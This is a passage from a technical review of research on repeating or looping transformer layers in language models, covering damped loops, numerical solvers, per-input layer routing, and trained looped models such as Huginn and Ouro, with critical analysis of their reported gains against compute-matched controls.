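| HellaSwag | +0.19 | +0.12 | +0.16 |
| MMLU | +0.56 | +0.25 | −0.55 |

None of these changes is larger than its standard error. Across all three methods, only one of the 51 results is larger than its standard error, and it is a gain of 1.36 points on GSM8K for the smaller Gemma model with the moving average.

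The direction of the changes is more informative for Gemma. The uniform method improved eight of the nine results that remain after excluding one tie and WinoGrande, which was used to choose the windows. If the loop made no difference, a result at least this good would occur about 2 percent of the time, so Gemma probably benefits by a few tenths of a point. For Llama, only one of the four remaining results improved.

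Lys and colleagues attribute this difference to Gemma's extra normalisation, which would stop updates from growing between passes. However, the two families differ in many other ways, and the Qwen3 models that gained from damping use ordinary pre-norm layers. Llama's MMLU result is also hard to interpret, because the unmodified model scored only 34.5 percent, far below its usual score.

With the random noise that Lys and colleagues used as a control, the model usually scored lower than with the loop, but never more than 0.8 points below the unmodified model. Either the change is small or the later layers are insensitive to most directions, and in a space with thousands of dimensions a random direction will usually miss the few that matter. Beating noise is therefore an easy test. The uniform method may enlarge the window's update by half or more, so a harder test would compare the loop with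 the ordinary update enlarged by the same amount.

### Better solvers gave worse results

If the true x(1) were the best input for the later layers, computing it more accurately should help. The midpoint method takes a trial half-step, calculates the rate there and uses that rate for the whole step. Heun's method averages the rates at the start and end of a step, and the classical Runge-Kutta method combines four rates. All three usually follow a smooth path more closely than Euler's method does.

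Chen and colleagues found that all three solvers did worse than damped Euler steps on layers 12 to 15 of Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They scored 0.65 to 0.92 points lower with whole-window repetition and 1.90 to 2.34 points lower with layer-by-layer repetition. Damping had gained only about half a point over the unmodified model, so all three solvers did worse than not looping at all.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the window doesn't follow a smooth path. Alternatively, the solvers may have approximated x(1) well, but x(1) is a worse input than g(x). Berghaus, Zela and colleagues (2026) provide evidence to distinguish these explanations in *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Adaptive Looping*. They applied the same damped update to nine middle layers of Von, a 395-million-parameter model that chooses among given answers. On a smooth path, the error of Euler's method shrinks in proportion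 to 1/K, and Von's outputs converged at this rate even when it had not been trained with a loop.

The numerical method worked as the theory predicts, but the untrained loop's average accuracy fell with every added pass. With four passes, accuracy on decision tasks unlike those in training fell from 76.4 to 73.6 percent. This shows that a loop can lose accuracy while approaching x(1) smoothly. Qwen3's path could still be rough, because Von is a different kind of model and nine layers is a wide window.

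Berghaus and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Queiruga and colleagues, who changed the solver in networks already trained as differential equations. The change worked for networks trained with a higher-order method but failed for those trained with Euler steps. A network trained with one large step apparently comes to depend on that step, including its error. After Von had been trained with the damped loop, the midpoint method did improve its accuracy on long problems.

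### Whether the passes converge

Other methods search for a fixed point, a stream that the window leaves unchanged. If the window is a contraction, meaning it always brings two different inputs closer together, repeated passes converge on a single fixed point. Anderson acceleration and Aitken's method extrapolate from earlier steps to reach it sooner. Aitken's method scored at least 7 points lower than two damped steps, and Anderson acceleration scored 1 to 18 points lower.

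Chen and colleagues infer that the window isn't a contraction, but accuracy alone can't establish this. The earlier toy layer, which moves x halfway towards 10, is a contraction. A perfect accelerator would take the stream straight to 10, but the later layers received 5 throughout training, so accuracy could still fall. The low scores do count against the idea that the middle layers are converging on a better answer and only need more passes to reach it.

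Berghaus and colleagues found more direct evidence by adding random noise to the stream between passes in one trained version of Von. A contraction would have shrunk the disturbance, but most of it lasted to the end of the loop, and large disturbances grew. In the frozen Qwen3 model, the drift in the stream's direction described earlier also suggests that full-size passes don't settle.

### Refinement or cancellation

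For K = 2, the difference between the damped output and the ordinary output is

½ [F(x + ½F(x)) − F(x)].

If the window's update from the halfway point is nearly the same as its update from x, the two terms cancel and the loop returns almost exactly g(x), using twice the computation. If a full second update would instead be r times the first, as in the earlier calculation, and the update changes evenly along the way, the damped total is (3 + r)/4 times the first update. This is 0.875 for r = 0.5 and 1.05 for r = 1.2, compared with naive totals of 1.5 and 2.2. Anchoring with β = 0.5 halves the remaining difference from g(x).

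Damping therefore works mainly by cancelling the repetition. Sukthanker and Cameron similarly describe the damped loop as a finer version of the same update and "not added depth". The loop's stability up to 24 passes also fits this explanation, because if each pass added something, the results should keep improving for a while.

The small remaining difference could still help, since g(x) is the best input only on average over the training text. The gain on MMLU-Pro suggests that it sometimes does. That gain might come from refinement, in which the second update contains something the first lacked, or just from a slightly smaller or larger update. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct, damped looping lowered perplexity on LAMBADA from 7.30 to 7.01, but merely making an overconfident model less confident could have had the same effect.

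A discrepancy in the paper shows how easily the two could be confused. Chen and colleagues' printed algorithm takes one damped step fewer than their formula. With K = 2 and β = 0.5, the algorithm as printed would run the window twice on the same input and return x + 0.75F(x), a weaker version of the ordinary update. This is probably a misprint, but the control described earlier, which multiplies the first update by a constant, should therefore include constants below 1, such as 0.75 or 0.9. Running that control on MMLU-Pro would show whether the gain there needs a second pass.

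## Choosing which layers to repeat for each input

Repeating a window of layers can lower a model's average accuracy and still correct its answers to particular questions. In *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-Time Versatility of LLMs*, Štefánik, Kadlčík and colleagues (2026) repeated every window of up to four layers in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. The model answered GSM8K problems without writing out any steps. Averaged over all the windows, accuracy fell from 30.0 percent to 25.8 at K = 2, 19.2 at K = 3, 11.5 at K = 4 and 7.0 at K = 5. But they also searched for a separate layer order for each training problem, and for 61 percent of the problems the model normally got wrong, they found an order that gave the right answer.

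Suppose a second pass through a window of layers corrects 8 answers in every 100 but makes 12 correct ones wrong. Repeating the window for every question would lower accuracy by 4 points. Repeating it only for the 8 questions it corrects would raise accuracy by 8 points, but that requires knowing which questions those are.

### Searching with the answer known

In *Skip a Layer or Loop it?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2025) estimated how well a model could perform if its layers were chosen perfectly for each input. Their method, Chain-of-Layers (CoLa), searches for a separate sequence of layers, called a path, for each question. It starts from the standard order and makes edits, each of which either skips the next one to four layers or repeats them up to four extra times (K = 5). Edits can be combined, so a path might skip layers 9 and 10 and run layers 20 to 22 twice.

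There are far too many paths to try them all. CoLa uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from game-playing programs, which spends most of its trials near options that have worked so far. Each node of the tree is a path, and each branch is an edit. One trial has four steps:

1. Start at the standard order and follow the highest-scoring branches to a path whose edits are still unexplored.
2. Create new paths from it by skipping or repeating layers.
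3. Run the model on the question along a new path, and give a reward of 1 if the output matches the known correct answer.
4. Add the reward to the totals of that path and of the paths that led to it.

The score that guides the first step is

Q/v + c√(ln V / v) − λ × (layer runs in the path)/N,

where Q is a path's total reward, v is the number of times the search has visited it, V is the total number of trials and N is the model's number of layers. The first term favours paths that have succeeded, the second favours paths with few visits, and the third favours short paths. Li and colleagues set λ to 5, so dropping a fifth of the layers raises the score by 1, as much as going from never being right to always being right.

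Li and colleagues ran 200 trials per question on 500 questions from each of seven tests: the easy and challenging parts of ARC, and five difficulty levels of a mathematics collection called DART-Math. The models were Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE, each with and without instruction tuning. They report that the search corrected more than 60 percent of wrong answers and found a shorter path for more than 75 percent of right ones. Their accuracy figures imply a lower share of corrections, about 53 percent across all models and tests combined. The search corrected nearly all the wrong answers on ARC, but only 15 to 40 percent of those at the hardest level of DART-Math.

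### How much luck could explain

Computing the reward in step 3 requires the correct answer, so the search can't help with a question whose answer nobody knows. The search shows that a path to the right answer exists, but any process that produces enough different answers will eventually produce the right one.

If each of 50 altered paths independently had a 5 percent chance of giving the right answer, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. With 200 paths, it would be above 99.9 percent. But each path would still be wrong 95 percent of the time, so the collection would be useless without a way to tell which path to trust.

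CoLa's results on ARC look a lot like the results of repeated guessing. Ten independent guesses among four options include the right one 94 percent of the time. All six models reached exactly 95.8 percent on ARC-Easy, although their ordinary scores ranged from 24.8 to 76.0 percent. This shared ceiling suggests that the search kept going until it had covered the options. Mathematics answers are harder to guess, but with 200 trials, each path needs only a small chance of being right. The highest score at the hardest level, 47.8 percent, is what independent paths would produce if each had about one chance in 300 of success.

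Real paths share most of their layers and tend to fail on the same questions, so a search over them is less likely to find a correct answer by luck. If the 50 paths formed ten groups, and all paths within a group always gave the same answer, at least one path would succeed only 40 percent of the time. Differences in difficulty between questions have a similar effect. If every path had a 10 percent chance on half of the questions and no chance on the rest, the average would still be 5 percent, but the search would succeed on only about half of the questions.

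Štefánik and colleagues measured this correlation. The instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model answered 60.1 percent of their MMLU questions correctly with its layers in the standard order. With ten more paths found by a search, at least one of the eleven gave the correct answer to 82.7 percent of the questions. If the paths had the same accuracies but their errors were independent, that figure would have been 97.4 percent, so the 22.6-point rise is no evidence that the paths have complementary strengths.

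They also checked whether successes were repeatable, using ARC-AGI puzzles in which the model had to infer a rule from example grids and pick the correct output from four options. A search similar to CoLa's appeared to repair 82 of the 181 puzzles that the DeepSeek model had missed. When they put the options in three new orders and required a right answer in all three, only 38 of the 82 still counted as repaired. Of the 333 paths that the search had accepted, 119 passed this test, far more than the 1.6 percent expected from guessing. Some repairs are therefore real, but a search that checks each answer only once can overstate their number by a factor of two.

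### Routers trained on successful paths

A practical system has to choose which layers to repeat without knowing the correct answer. In *Dr.LLM*, Heakl, Gubri and colleagues (2025) trained a small router network for every layer of a frozen model. Each router takes averages of the residual stream over eight stretches of the question and decides once whether to skip the layer, run it or run it twice. To get training data, Heakl and colleagues ran a search like CoLa's, with 50 trials per question, and kept 4,000 paths that gave right answers on ARC and DART-Math. About 30 percent of these paths corrected a mistake, and the rest kept a right answer while using fewer layers.

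The routers raised accuracy by an average of 2.25 points across six models on held-out questions from the same two sources, but accuracy fell by an average of 0.85 points on eight other benchmarks.

They rarely repeated layers. Heakl and colleagues report shares of 2.3 percent for repeats and 7.6 percent for skips. Their counts for the training paths give lower shares, with 1,457 repeats and 4,399 skips among nearly 127,000 decisions, but the ratio is again about one to three. The routers were also poor at learning when to repeat. Even with the most detailed summaries of the stream, they reproduced only 23 percent of the repeats in the training paths.

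Other groups have struggled to reproduce the gains. In *MACRO*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) trained Dr.LLM routers for six models, and five of the models did worse than without routing. Štefánik and colleagues trained routers on 490 MMLU questions, and average accuracy across seven models fell from 66.0 to 62.3 percent on other questions. The reimplementations may have caused some of these failures.

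Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Skip a Layer or Loop It?*, replaced CoLa's search with a predictor that chooses the whole path before the model runs. This system, Program-of-Layers (PoLar), encodes the question with a separate text-embedding model, then divides the layers into groups of up to four and skips each group or runs it once or twice. The predictor has about 2 million parameters and learned from successful paths that a search had found for 4,130 DART-Math questions. The table shows accuracy on held-out questions, averaged over the five difficulty levels, when PoLar chose a single path.

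| Model | Standard order | PoLar | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.0 | 35.2 | +2.3 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 25.1 | 32.1 | +7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.7 | 20.0 | +13.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.8 | 32.5 | +5.7 |

These gains don't depend on knowing the answer. But the prompt told the models to output only a final answer, and Qwen2.5-3B got 17.7 percent of the easiest problems right with its layers in the standard order, so PoLar may partly be correcting poor performance under that instruction. Li and colleagues report larger gains for five paths, but they count a question as solved if any of the five is right, so picking the right path still requires knowing the answer. By the same measure, five PoLar paths solved 51.2 percent of the problems with Llama, while five randomly sampled answers from the unmodified model solved 43.8 percent.

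Li and colleagues don't report how often PoLar chose each action. With the 24-layer Qwen1.5-MoE model, PoLar averaged 23.3 layer runs on the easiest problems and 23.8 on the hardest, so it skipped slightly more layers than it repeated. When Štefánik and colleagues trained the predictor on their 490 MMLU questions, it left the standard layer order almost unchanged and matched the unmodified models' average of 66.0 percent.

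### Choosing from a few solved examples

Štefánik and colleagues' own method needs no training. For each MMLU subject, it takes ten questions with known answers and searches for the path through the layers that gives those answers the highest average probability. It then runs each new question through both the normal path and the altered one, and uses the altered path's answer only if the model is more confident in it by a set margin.

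The chosen paths lowered average accuracy from 66.0 to 63.7 percent without the confidence check, but raised it to 67.4 percent with the check. Most of that gain came from the weak DeepSeek model, which rose from 24.2 to 30.9 percent. The other six models gained an average of 0.4 points.

The largest gain was on ARC-AGI, where the method chose a path for each puzzle from its two or three solved examples. The DeepSeek model's accuracy on 177 new puzzles rose from 27.1 to 42.9 percent, and to 54.0 percent with a vote across 15 paths. But the stronger Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 73.3 to 69.9 percent. Even for the DeepSeek model, the benefit of choosing a path for each puzzle is doubtful, because repeating layers 15 to 18 on every puzzle scored 44.6 percent. Voting scored higher, but it combines 15 paths instead of choosing one.

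Two further results suggest why choosing is hard. A probe trained on some windows for a problem could predict fairly well which other windows would correct that same problem when repeated, scoring 0.76 where 0.5 is guessing. Across different problems, its score fell to 0.55. When Štefánik and colleagues gave the selection method 95 candidate paths instead of 5, the best path in hindsight became more accurate, but the path the method chose became less accurate. This drop came from the same selection effect as in the searches for fixed windows.

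Batorski and colleagues searched for one path per benchmark instead of one per question, using separate questions for the search, the final selection and the test. Accuracy rose by an average of 12.7 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 13.0 for a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters, but by only 0.8 to 1.5 points for four stronger models. For example, running layers 3 to 7 of Qwen3-1.7B twice raised its GSM8K accuracy from 43.4 to 69.5 percent. Repeating a fixed window of layers can therefore bring a large gain, at least in a model that starts out weak on the task.

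### Whether the gains come from repetition

In both papers, Li and colleagues also ran searches that allowed only skips or only repeats. The table gives average accuracy over all their models and tests.

| Edits allowed | CoLa (2025) | PoLar's search (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 | 20.0 |
| Skips only | 38.1 | 31.5 |
| Repeats only | 32.9 | 39.8 |
| Both | 60.8 | 62.8 |

Skipping did better in the first study and repeating in the second. A search succeeds if any path gives the right answer, so these scores depend on the variety of the answers as well as their accuracy. A type of edit that makes the model's answers much more varied would score well even if it made the average path less accurate, and allowing both skipping and repeating would increase the variety further.

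Systems that choose layers without access to the correct answer provide better evidence, and the results for Dr.LLM favour skipping layers over repeating them. When Heakl and colleagues adjusted the routers in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to skip slightly more often, accuracy rose a little, while adjusting them towards repetition mostly added computation.

PoLar's results on MMLU-Pro raise the same doubt. With Llama 3.2 3B, it averaged 44.5 percent over 13 subjects, compared with 25.6 for the unmodified model. MindSkip, which can skip the attention part of a layer but can't repeat anything, averaged 44.7 percent on the same test, so repetition wasn't necessary for that gain. But skipping alone isn't a general substitute for PoLar. On ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, MindSkip lowered accuracy from 78.4 to 9.0 percent, while PoLar raised it to 81.4.

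The strongest evidence for repetition comes from Štefánik and colleagues' searches. On the first 100 GSM8K problems, the searches found 634 altered paths that gave right answers, of which 123 only repeated layers, 505 both repeated and skipped layers, and 6 only skipped layers. None of the ARC-AGI repairs that still worked after the answer options were reordered used skips alone. The search proposed repeats only slightly more often than skips, so this imbalance probably reflects a real difference. The path that repeats layers 3 to 7 of Qwen3-1.7B skips nothing, so its GSM8K gain can't come from skipping.

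Even a gain that requires a second pass may not come from better reasoning. Batorski and colleagues applied the logit lens to Qwen3-1.7B while keeping its written reasoning fixed. With the layers in their standard order, the right answer became likely partway through the model but lost probability near the output. On the altered path, it stayed likely. They argue that the altered path mainly helps the model express an answer it has already computed.

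None of these studies trained the same router with and without the option to repeat layers, using the same questions and the same limit on the total number of layer runs. That comparison would show how much repeating layers helps beyond choosing which layers to run for each input.

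## What training adds, and whether a loop is worth its compute

Looping a frozen model's layers gives them inputs they never received in training. If the model trains with the loop, those layers receive their own output from the start, and gradient descent can adjust them to use it. Trained loops therefore show what frozen models lack. Researchers can also test repetition more strictly by training the same model without the loop and comparing the two.

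### How Huginn learns to use its own output

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model with only eight layers. The first two and the last two run once, and the four in between form the loop. When the loop runs K = 32 times, each token goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layer runs.

Let e be the stream leaving the first two layers and s_k the state after k passes. Each pass computes

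s_k = R(e, s_{k−1}),

where s₀ is random noise and R stands for the four looped layers plus a learned matrix that combines the two inputs. The original input e is therefore available on every pass. The earlier square-root example works the same way, since averaging a guess with 2 divided by the guess uses the number 2 at every step. A frozen window receives only its previous output, so anything it still needs from the original input has to survive there.

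Geiping and colleagues also drew K at random during training, with an average of about 32, though most draws were lower and a few were much higher. The last two layers therefore learned to use states produced by many different numbers of passes, whereas the later layers of an ordinary model receive only the result of one pass. Huginn's layers also normalise the stream itself after attention and after the MLP, so it can't keep growing from pass to pass as it can in a pre-norm model.

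Even so, two training runs failed. In the first, the vectors for all the tokens in a text became nearly identical. In the second, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous pass, and its perplexity was the same after 1 pass as after 32. The third run used different normalisation and a lower learning rate, and it worked. Training with a loop evidently lets a model use extra passes but doesn't ensure that it will.

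The finished model solved no GSM8K problems at K = 1 and 34.8 percent at K = 32. On WinoGrande, accuracy rose from 55.2 percent at K = 4 to 59.4 percent at K = 32. The results table lists HellaSwag accuracy as 48.7 percent at K = 16 and 65.2 percent at K = 32, but a graph in the same paper shows it near its peak after eight passes, so the table probably mixes two scoring methods.

The number of useful passes depended on the input. On the harder ARC questions, accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 passes when the prompt contained no worked examples, and after about 32 passes when it contained 25 to 50 examples.

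Geiping and colleagues also trained a matching model that ran the middle layers only once. After 180 billion training tokens, the looped model scored 9.0 percent on GSM8K and the non-looped model scored 1.8 percent. Looping added 2.2 points on ARC-Challenge and 7.4 on SciQ, which tests recall of scientific facts. These figures don't support their claim that looping helped more on hard tasks such as ARC-Challenge than on recall. The looped model also used about 16 times as many layer runs per token, so the comparison can't show whether looping was a good use of that computation.

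### Ouro inside and beyond its trained range

Ouro uses a simpler loop, running its entire stack of layers four times without re-injecting the input. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two versions on 7.7 trillion tokens. One has 1.4 billion parameters and 24 layers, and the other has 2.6 billion parameters and 48 layers.

Ouro makes a prediction after every pass, and all of these predictions count in training. A small added component, the exit gate, gives each pass t a probability p_t of being the last. The loss for each token is

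Σ p_t ℓ_t − β H(p),

where ℓ_t is the prediction loss after pass t, H(p) is the entropy of the exit probabilities and β sets the weight of that term. Without the entropy term, the gate tends to put all its probability on the last pass, and the earlier passes get no training signal. Zhu and colleagues started with eight passes but cut the number to four after the loss became unstable.

The table shows accuracy in percent at different pass counts. The "Thinking" model has extra training on written reasoning. OlympiadBench and AIME are sets of competition problems.

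| K | MMLU, 1.4B | MMLU, 2.6B | OlympiadBench, 2.6B Thinking | AIME 2025, 2.6B Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2 | 51.6 | 19.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 60.4 | 67.6 | 68.6 | 40.7 |
| 3 | 66.7 | 73.6 | 75.6 | 50.7 |
| 4 (trained) | 67.5 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 50.3 |
| 5 | 66.6 | 74.4 | 71.9 | 49.3 |
| 6 | 65.8 | 73.8 | 69.2 | 46.0 |
| 8 | 64.5 | 72.2 | 39.3 | 24.3 |

Nearly all the gain comes by the third pass. Beyond four passes, MMLU accuracy falls only slightly, but competition scores have roughly halved by K = 8. Sukthanker and Cameron's undamped loop in Qwen3-8B also severely hurt performance on written mathematics. Multiple-choice tests may therefore understate the harm from extra passes, in trained loops as well as frozen models.

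The low scores at K = 1 exaggerate the benefit of looping. Ouro's first pass was trained to prepare a state for three more passes, so its score is a poor estimate of how well an ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter model would do.

Comparisons with other models are also hard to interpret, because the models differ in more than looping. The smaller Ouro scored 82.4 percent on MATH-500, compared with 59.6 for Qwen3-4B, but 67.4 on MMLU, compared with 73.2. Running its layers four times takes about as much computation per token as an unlooped 5-billion-parameter model. The two models also trained on different data, and Ouro's later training included a lot of mathematics.

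Zhu and colleagues' small controlled experiments are more informative. They trained models with 1 to 40 million parameters to memorise invented biographies. Models with and without loops stored about 2 bits of information per parameter, so looping didn't increase the number of facts a model could hold.

Looping did help models apply rules repeatedly. In another task, models had to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions with up to 24 operations, keeping only the remainder after division by 23, without writing out any steps. A two-layer model run six times scored 78.0 percent. With the same amount of computation, twelve separate layers scored 34.8 percent and six layers run twice scored 35.1 percent. The task consists of many similar steps, which is where repeating one learned operation should help most.

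The exit gate can also save computation. In a later phase, Zhu and colleagues trained it to continue only when another pass would noticeably lower the loss. With an average of 2.5 passes, the smaller model scored about 66 percent on MMLU, close to its score with four. Getting routers to make similar choices in frozen models has been difficult, but Ouro's gate only determines when to stop a loop that usually helps.

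Training also changes which pass matters most for the key-value cache. Ouro's GSM8K score barely changed, from 78.9 to 78.85 percent, when it generated text with only the last pass's keys and values, but it fell to 18.7 percent with only the first pass's. In Chen and colleagues' frozen Qwen3-4B model, by contrast, the largest gain came from storing the keys and values of an ordinary single pass.

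### Whether each pass repeats the stages

Blayney and colleagues tested whether trained loops repeat the stages of inference on each pass. They measured how widely each layer's attention spreads over earlier tokens, and used linear probes and the logit lens to track the model's representation and prediction. In most of the models, each pass repeated the sequence of changes found in a comparable model without a loop.

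The choice of layers to loop determines which stages each pass repeats. In looped models converted from ordinary ones, the loop repeated the middle stages, while the layers outside it handled the first and last stages. Ouro loops all its layers, so each new pass has to return from the last stage to the first. Its logit-lens accuracy fell at the start of each later pass, then rose again. The early layers apparently turn a nearly finished prediction back into something the middle layers can use.

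A frozen model's early layers were never trained to do this, which may be one reason running the whole model twice fails so badly.

Huginn was an exception. Its attention didn't follow the pattern of any ordinary model that Blayney and colleagues compared it with, perhaps because Huginn normalises the stream so often. Linear probes on its state became more accurate over about the first ten passes, which is more consistent with iterative refinement than with a repeated sequence of stages.

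A loop can repeat the stages of inference on each pass and still converge. As the output of a whole pass approaches a fixed point, the output of each layer approaches its own fixed point, so the residual stream comes to repeat the same sequence of states on every pass.

To explain why re-injecting the input helps a loop settle, Blayney and colleagues write one pass as

x_{k+1} = A x_k + B e + (nonlinear terms),

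where A determines how much of the old state carries over and B determines how much of the original input the loop adds again. The earlier toy layer that moves x halfway towards 10 is the case where A halves the state and the input adds 5, so it settles. The one that always adds 5 keeps the whole of its old state, so it never does. An ordinary residual window also keeps all of x, because its output is x + F(x). It can still settle, but only if its updates shrink or cancel.

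If the spectral radius of A is below 1, the carried-over state would eventually fade if the loop added nothing new. The radius was between 0.45 and 0.52 in three converted models. Blayney and colleagues then trained small models with this value set directly, using an average of 8 passes and a maximum of 16. When they ran more than 16 passes, perplexity stayed steady in the model with a radius of 0.25, but at 1.0 it rose and the attention patterns drifted. This is better evidence than the contrast between Huginn, which settles, and Ouro, which drifts, because those two models differ in many other ways.

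Stability makes extra passes safe, but they have no effect once the model settles at a fixed point. Settling also doesn't show that the model has learned a good method. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) studies 64 small looped models that all scored 100 percent on problems like those in training. All 64 settled well before their last pass, but their accuracy on longer problems ranged from 0 to 100 percent.

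### Converting an existing model

Few groups can afford to train a model like Ouro, so others have added loops to existing models. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) identifies two central problems: preserving what the original model could do, and making the state that returns to the start of the loop resemble the inputs that the first looped layer was trained to receive. A frozen model with K = 1 solves the first problem automatically, but nothing in its training addresses the second.

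*Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2025) uses a curriculum that gradually raises the number of passes through the loop during training. According to Sukthanker and Cameron, this took about 50 billion tokens for models with a billion parameters, and the extra passes then helped on mathematics.

Encode-Think-Decode, by Koishekenov, Lipani and Cancedda (2025), repeats only a few middle layers, chosen because they do the "thinking", while the early layers encode the input and the late layers decode the result. The method reruns a late phase of the model's original training with the loop in place, which also took about 50 billion tokens for a billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Its reported gains in reasoning are large, but the extra training could account for some of them.

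Kapl and colleagues applied this approach with a better control. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models for a final phase on data with more mathematics, either normally or with layers 8 to 11 running twice. The loop raised the ordinary model's GSM8K score from 10.6 to 12.6 percent. In a depth-grown model, which had gained its middle layers by duplication, the loop raised the score from 13.3 to 17.4 percent. The standard error is about one point, so the gain in the grown model is more convincing.

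Depth-grown models benefited from repetition even without training for it, but the final phase of training made both depth-grown and ordinary models more tolerant of extra passes. On a variable-tracking task, the ordinary model had lost accuracy at K = 4, but after training with K = 2 it improved slightly at K = 4.

Another of their experiments shows that a model can benefit from repetition and still be very sensitive to the order of its layers. A model that consisted of four layers run six times scored 33.8 percent on simple reasoning tasks, twice the score of four layers run once. But swapping a single layer in the middle of its running order did much more damage than the same change in an ordinary 24-layer model. A looped model with separate layers at each end and a loop only in the middle was as robust as the ordinary one.

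### Where trained loops stop improving

Even a model that trains with many passes gains less and less from them. For four-layer models trained with up to 12 passes, *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) fits accuracy to

accuracy = α log(D) + β,

where D is the total number of layer runs and α and β are constants for each type of task. Every doubling of K adds the same amount, so going from 6 passes to 12 helps only as much as going from 1 to 2.

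This pattern does not always hold with more passes. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, trained models from scratch with 70 million to 1 billion parameters and up to 32 passes, and measured their loss on held-out text. Up to 16 passes usually helped, but the gains shrank and then reversed in some models, and some training runs became unstable. The reversals were clearest in the models with 70 and 100 million parameters, partly because only those were tested with 32 passes. Models trained on more text for their size could generally use more passes before the gains reversed.

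For a fixed number of parameters, looping the whole model usually gave the lowest loss, but when training compute was limited, looping only the middle third reduced loss more for the compute used. Layer-by-layer repetition was competitive with whole-window repetition in some small models at K = 2, but did worse in larger models.

Ekbote and colleagues suspected that using the same weights on every pass limits what later passes can do, so they gave each pass its own small adjustment to the shared weights. This increased the parameter count by 1 to 4 percent. It made little difference at K = 2 but clearly helped at K = 4 and 8. A model with twice as many separate layers still did better for similar training compute, so adding layers is better than repeating them if memory allows.

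Looping can nevertheless save training compute when a model has already seen a lot of data. Ekbote and colleagues compared unlooped models trained on 160 tokens per parameter with models that ran twice and trained on half as much text. The looped models reached a given loss with less training compute. Each token they generate takes about twice as much computation, so in a heavily used model the extra computation could be many times the training saving.

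### Comparing a loop with its twin

Many experiments compare a looped model only with the model it started from. If the loop came with extra training, the measured difference includes the effect of that training. Sukthanker and Cameron therefore require a loop to pass two tests.

A loop is worth its compute only if the looped model outperforms two unlooped models. The first is otherwise identical and trains on the same data for the same number of steps. The second is the most accurate unlooped alternative that uses no more compute than the looped model.

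Loops were added to Qwen3.5 base models with 0.8, 4 and 9 billion parameters while they were being trained into reasoning models. The loops ran 6 of 24 layers twice in the smallest model and 8 of 32 in the others, which multiplied the compute per token by 1.25. Some of the larger models also ran one MLP extra times, which raised the factor to 1.29. The short fine-tune used 100 million tokens of worked solutions, and the long one used 400 to 464 million. The table shows average accuracy over two to five tests, mostly mathematical.

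| Model | Training | Twin | Looped | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | Short fine-tune | 44.2 | 48.3 | < 0.001 |
| 4B | Short fine-tune | 82.7 | 82.3 | 0.55 |
| 9B | Short fine-tune | 86.5 | 85.9 | 0.21 |
| 4B | Light fine-tune, then reinforcement learning | 65.1 | 66.3 | 0.42 |
| 9B | Light fine-tune, then reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 72.5 | 0.86 |
| 4B | Long fine-tune | 59.7 | 59.7 | 0.98 |
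| 9B | Long fine-tune | 67.6 | 66.3 | 0.16 |

Only the smallest model gained, and it did so in all four training runs. Part of the improvement came from finishing more answers before the token limit, but not all of it. On GSM8K problems that both models finished, the looped model was right 79.1 percent of the time and its unlooped twin 75.6 percent.

The larger models had little room to improve on GSM8K, where scores were already close to the ceiling, but the 4-billion-parameter model had room on AIME and GPQA-Diamond. It solved fewer than half of the problems on these benchmarks, and the unlooped 9-billion-parameter model scored 6 to 13 points higher. Looping changed the 4-billion-parameter model's scores on them by less than one point.

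Sukthanker and Cameron estimated how large a worthwhile gain would be. Across five tests, the 9-billion-parameter model had 2.25 times the parameters of the smaller one and scored 7.9 points higher. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of compute, a loop that costs 1.29 times as much should add

(log 1.29 / log 2.25) × 7.9 ≈ 2.5 points.

The measured effect at 4 billion parameters was 0.0 ± 1.1 points, which rules out a gain of that size. The evidence at 9 billion is weaker because the long fine-tune was run only once.

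The long fine-tune looped eight layers at the start of the model, so it doesn't show whether repeating the middle would have helped. Another recipe, anchored recurrent depth, looped a middle window of the 4-billion-parameter model, but the middle position wasn't enough to make the loop useful. The recipe kept the one-pass output close to the original and rewarded the model when a second pass made the right answer more likely. When it was applied before the reasoning training, the model scored 58.7 percent, against 59.2 for the control. Applying it after the reasoning training lowered accuracy from 60.3 to 51.0 percent.

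### Comparing a loop with other uses of the same compute

The extra computation could instead be used for longer answers. Small reasoning models often repeat themselves until they reach the token limit, so Sukthanker and Cameron also tested budget forcing, a rule that ends the reasoning 512 tokens before the limit and makes the model give its answer. The rule alone raised the unlooped 0.8-billion-parameter model from 44 to 54 percent, well above the looped model's 48. Applying it to only one of the two models would therefore determine which one scored higher.

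The table compares each looped model with the best unlooped alternative of no greater cost, averaged over GSM8K and MATH-500.

| Model | Setting | Best unlooped | Looped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | Short fine-tune | 45.1 | 48.0 |
| 0.8B | Budget forcing for both | 54.8 | 57.3 |
| 0.8B | Budget forcing and three times the fine-tuning for both | 60.2 | 64.1 |
| 4B | Budget forcing for both | 88.2 | 87.7 |
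| 9B | Budget forcing for both | 90.2 | 90.2 |

The smallest model's loop passed the second test in every setting, but its gain with budget forcing came almost entirely from GSM8K. That gain also depended somewhat on how many tokens the rule reserved for the answer. When the rule reserved 1,024 instead of 512, the gain at the usual token limit was no longer significant, though that check used only one training run.

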